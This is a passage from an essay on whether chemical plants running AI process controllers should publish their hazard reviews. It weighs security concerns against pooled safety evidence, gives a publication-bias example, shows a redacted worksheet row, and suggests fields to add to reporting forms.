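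EPA cited evidence for disclosure when it restored access in 2024. Two studies showed that available information had not contributed to criminal acts, and that the industries now in the programme had suffered no intentional events since the 1970s. Another found that well-informed communities were better prepared for accidents. EDGI argues that EPA has not substantiated the security concern behind its latest proposal.

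That evidence supports publishing chemical names and a plant's accident history much more strongly than publishing a HAZOP. HAZOP worksheets list ways to cause an accident and the equipment that would prevent each one, so they would be close to a set of instructions for someone who had broken into the control system. Plants do not normally publish them, so the lack of attacks since the 1970s is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

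A company may also object that its findings apply only to its own site. This is partly right, because the Guidelines require a separate assessment for each plant, and an engineer who copied the Yokkaichi limits to another column could do harm. But many hazards have the same causes at different sites, even if the numbers differ. A frozen sensor can mislead any controller that relies on it, and operators at every plant need to know what the valves will do when someone stops the AI.

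Publication could also make the analysis worse. Team members who expect journalists or lawyers to read their worksheets may soften the description of a bad accident, or mention an embarrassing cause only in private. This seems a good reason to keep the full discussion inside the plant, but a weaker reason to withhold the final list of safeguards, which the company should be willing to defend.

### The case for publication

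Companies could learn faster by pooling the results of their trials. One controller would need to run for about 34 years without a dangerous error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below HSE's figure of 0.088 a year. Nine similar controllers would provide 36 years of operation in four years. If none of them made a dangerous error, the 95% upper bound on their average error rate would be about 0.083 a year.

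The controllers would have to be similar enough to count together, and companies with bad results would have to publish too, because voluntary reports of success can mislead readers even if every report is true. Suppose 20 plants each run a controller for four years, and each controller makes a dangerous error once every four years on average. About seven of the plants would see no errors. If only those seven published, readers would see 28 years of operation without an error and calculate an upper bound of about 0.11 errors a year, less than half the true rate of 0.25.

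Sharing hazard reviews would be especially useful to smaller companies. Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing about a second FKDPP service for simpler equipment, such as devices in semiconductor plants. Customers without advanced AI knowledge can build a control model themselves, and they are responsible for ensuring safety before starting it. The service supports control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, too fast for an operator to check each action. A worked hazard review from an experienced plant would help these customers know what to look for.

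Publication would also let outsiders check the analysis. JSR and Yokogawa evaluated their own project, and an outside engineer might notice a missing cause or a shared sensor that they had overlooked because they knew the project well. The engineer would need a lot of information about the column. Most members of the public could not use that information, but one competent reader may be enough to find an error.

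The companies' own publicity strengthens the case for disclosure. Tanoguchi said in the same interview that many people doubt AI's abilities, "so we test properly and ensure safety", and cited Yokkaichi as a success. A buyer might reasonably ask for the evidence. Yokogawa could reply that it shows serious customers the details under a confidentiality agreement, and that plant engineers can judge them better than the public can. That would help a buyer with the skill and bargaining power to insist on seeing the details, but not people who live near the plant or readers of the trade press who see only the claim.

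A sensible rule would be for companies to disclose at least enough evidence to support their public claims. A company that advertises its AI as safe should explain what protects the plant when the AI is wrong, but a company that only announces a steam saving need not publish its interlock design.

### Publishing part of the file

A company could publish its worksheets with the sensitive details removed. In this invented row, the public copy keeps the reasoning and drops the equipment numbers and settings:

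| Column | Plant's copy | Public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More level in column C-12 | More level in a distillation column |
| Cause | AI holds valve V-3 at 25% after sensor L-7 freezes at 50% | AI holds a valve still after a level sensor freezes |
| Safeguard | Sensor L-9 trips steam valve V-8 at 85% | High-level trip; sensor not shared with the AI |
| Time to respond | Flooding after 40 minutes; operator needs 13 | About three times as long as the operator needs |
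| Action | Named engineer to test the trip by 3 March | Trip test completed before direct control |

The ratio in the fourth row lets readers judge the operator's chances without knowing how fast the column floods. A company could still remove the most worrying rows, so it should also publish how many rows the full worksheet has and how many it withheld. Even the shortened safeguard entry gives an attacker some information, so the plant's security staff would need to approve it.

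Another option is for an independent reviewer to read the whole file and publish only a conclusion. The American rule already lets companies combine full access with confidentiality agreements, but for the people who prepare the analysis, not for outsiders. Its compliance audits need only one person who knows the process, who may be an employee. The 2024 EPA rule added requirements for third-party audits, but according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the agency has suggested removing or changing them.

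A reviewer who declares the AI safe should also identify the version of the model, state whether an operator approved each action, list the documents they read, and disclose who paid for the review. Without these details, the statement would be of little use. It should also expire when the company replaces the model. Otherwise, a review of the 2021 advisory system could appear to cover a controller that runs on its own in 2026.

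Japan has already tried a less demanding approach, in which every company answers the same questions on a government form. Because Yokkaichi and ENEOS Corporation used the same headings, readers of the Liaison Council's summary can see that only ENEOS Corporation listed a signal for unfamiliar conditions. The main weakness is that a company can complete its entries without giving any numbers. The summary also has no place for test results or later versions of the model.

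The ministries could fix much of this by adding a few fields to the form: the method and date of the hazard review, whether the AI shares sensors with the protection system, who may stop the AI, and how often an interlock has acted since the AI started. They could also ask companies to file the form before the AI takes direct control and update it after each change, including when a trial fails. Missing updates would then be visible, so companies with bad results could no longer drop out of the record unnoticed.
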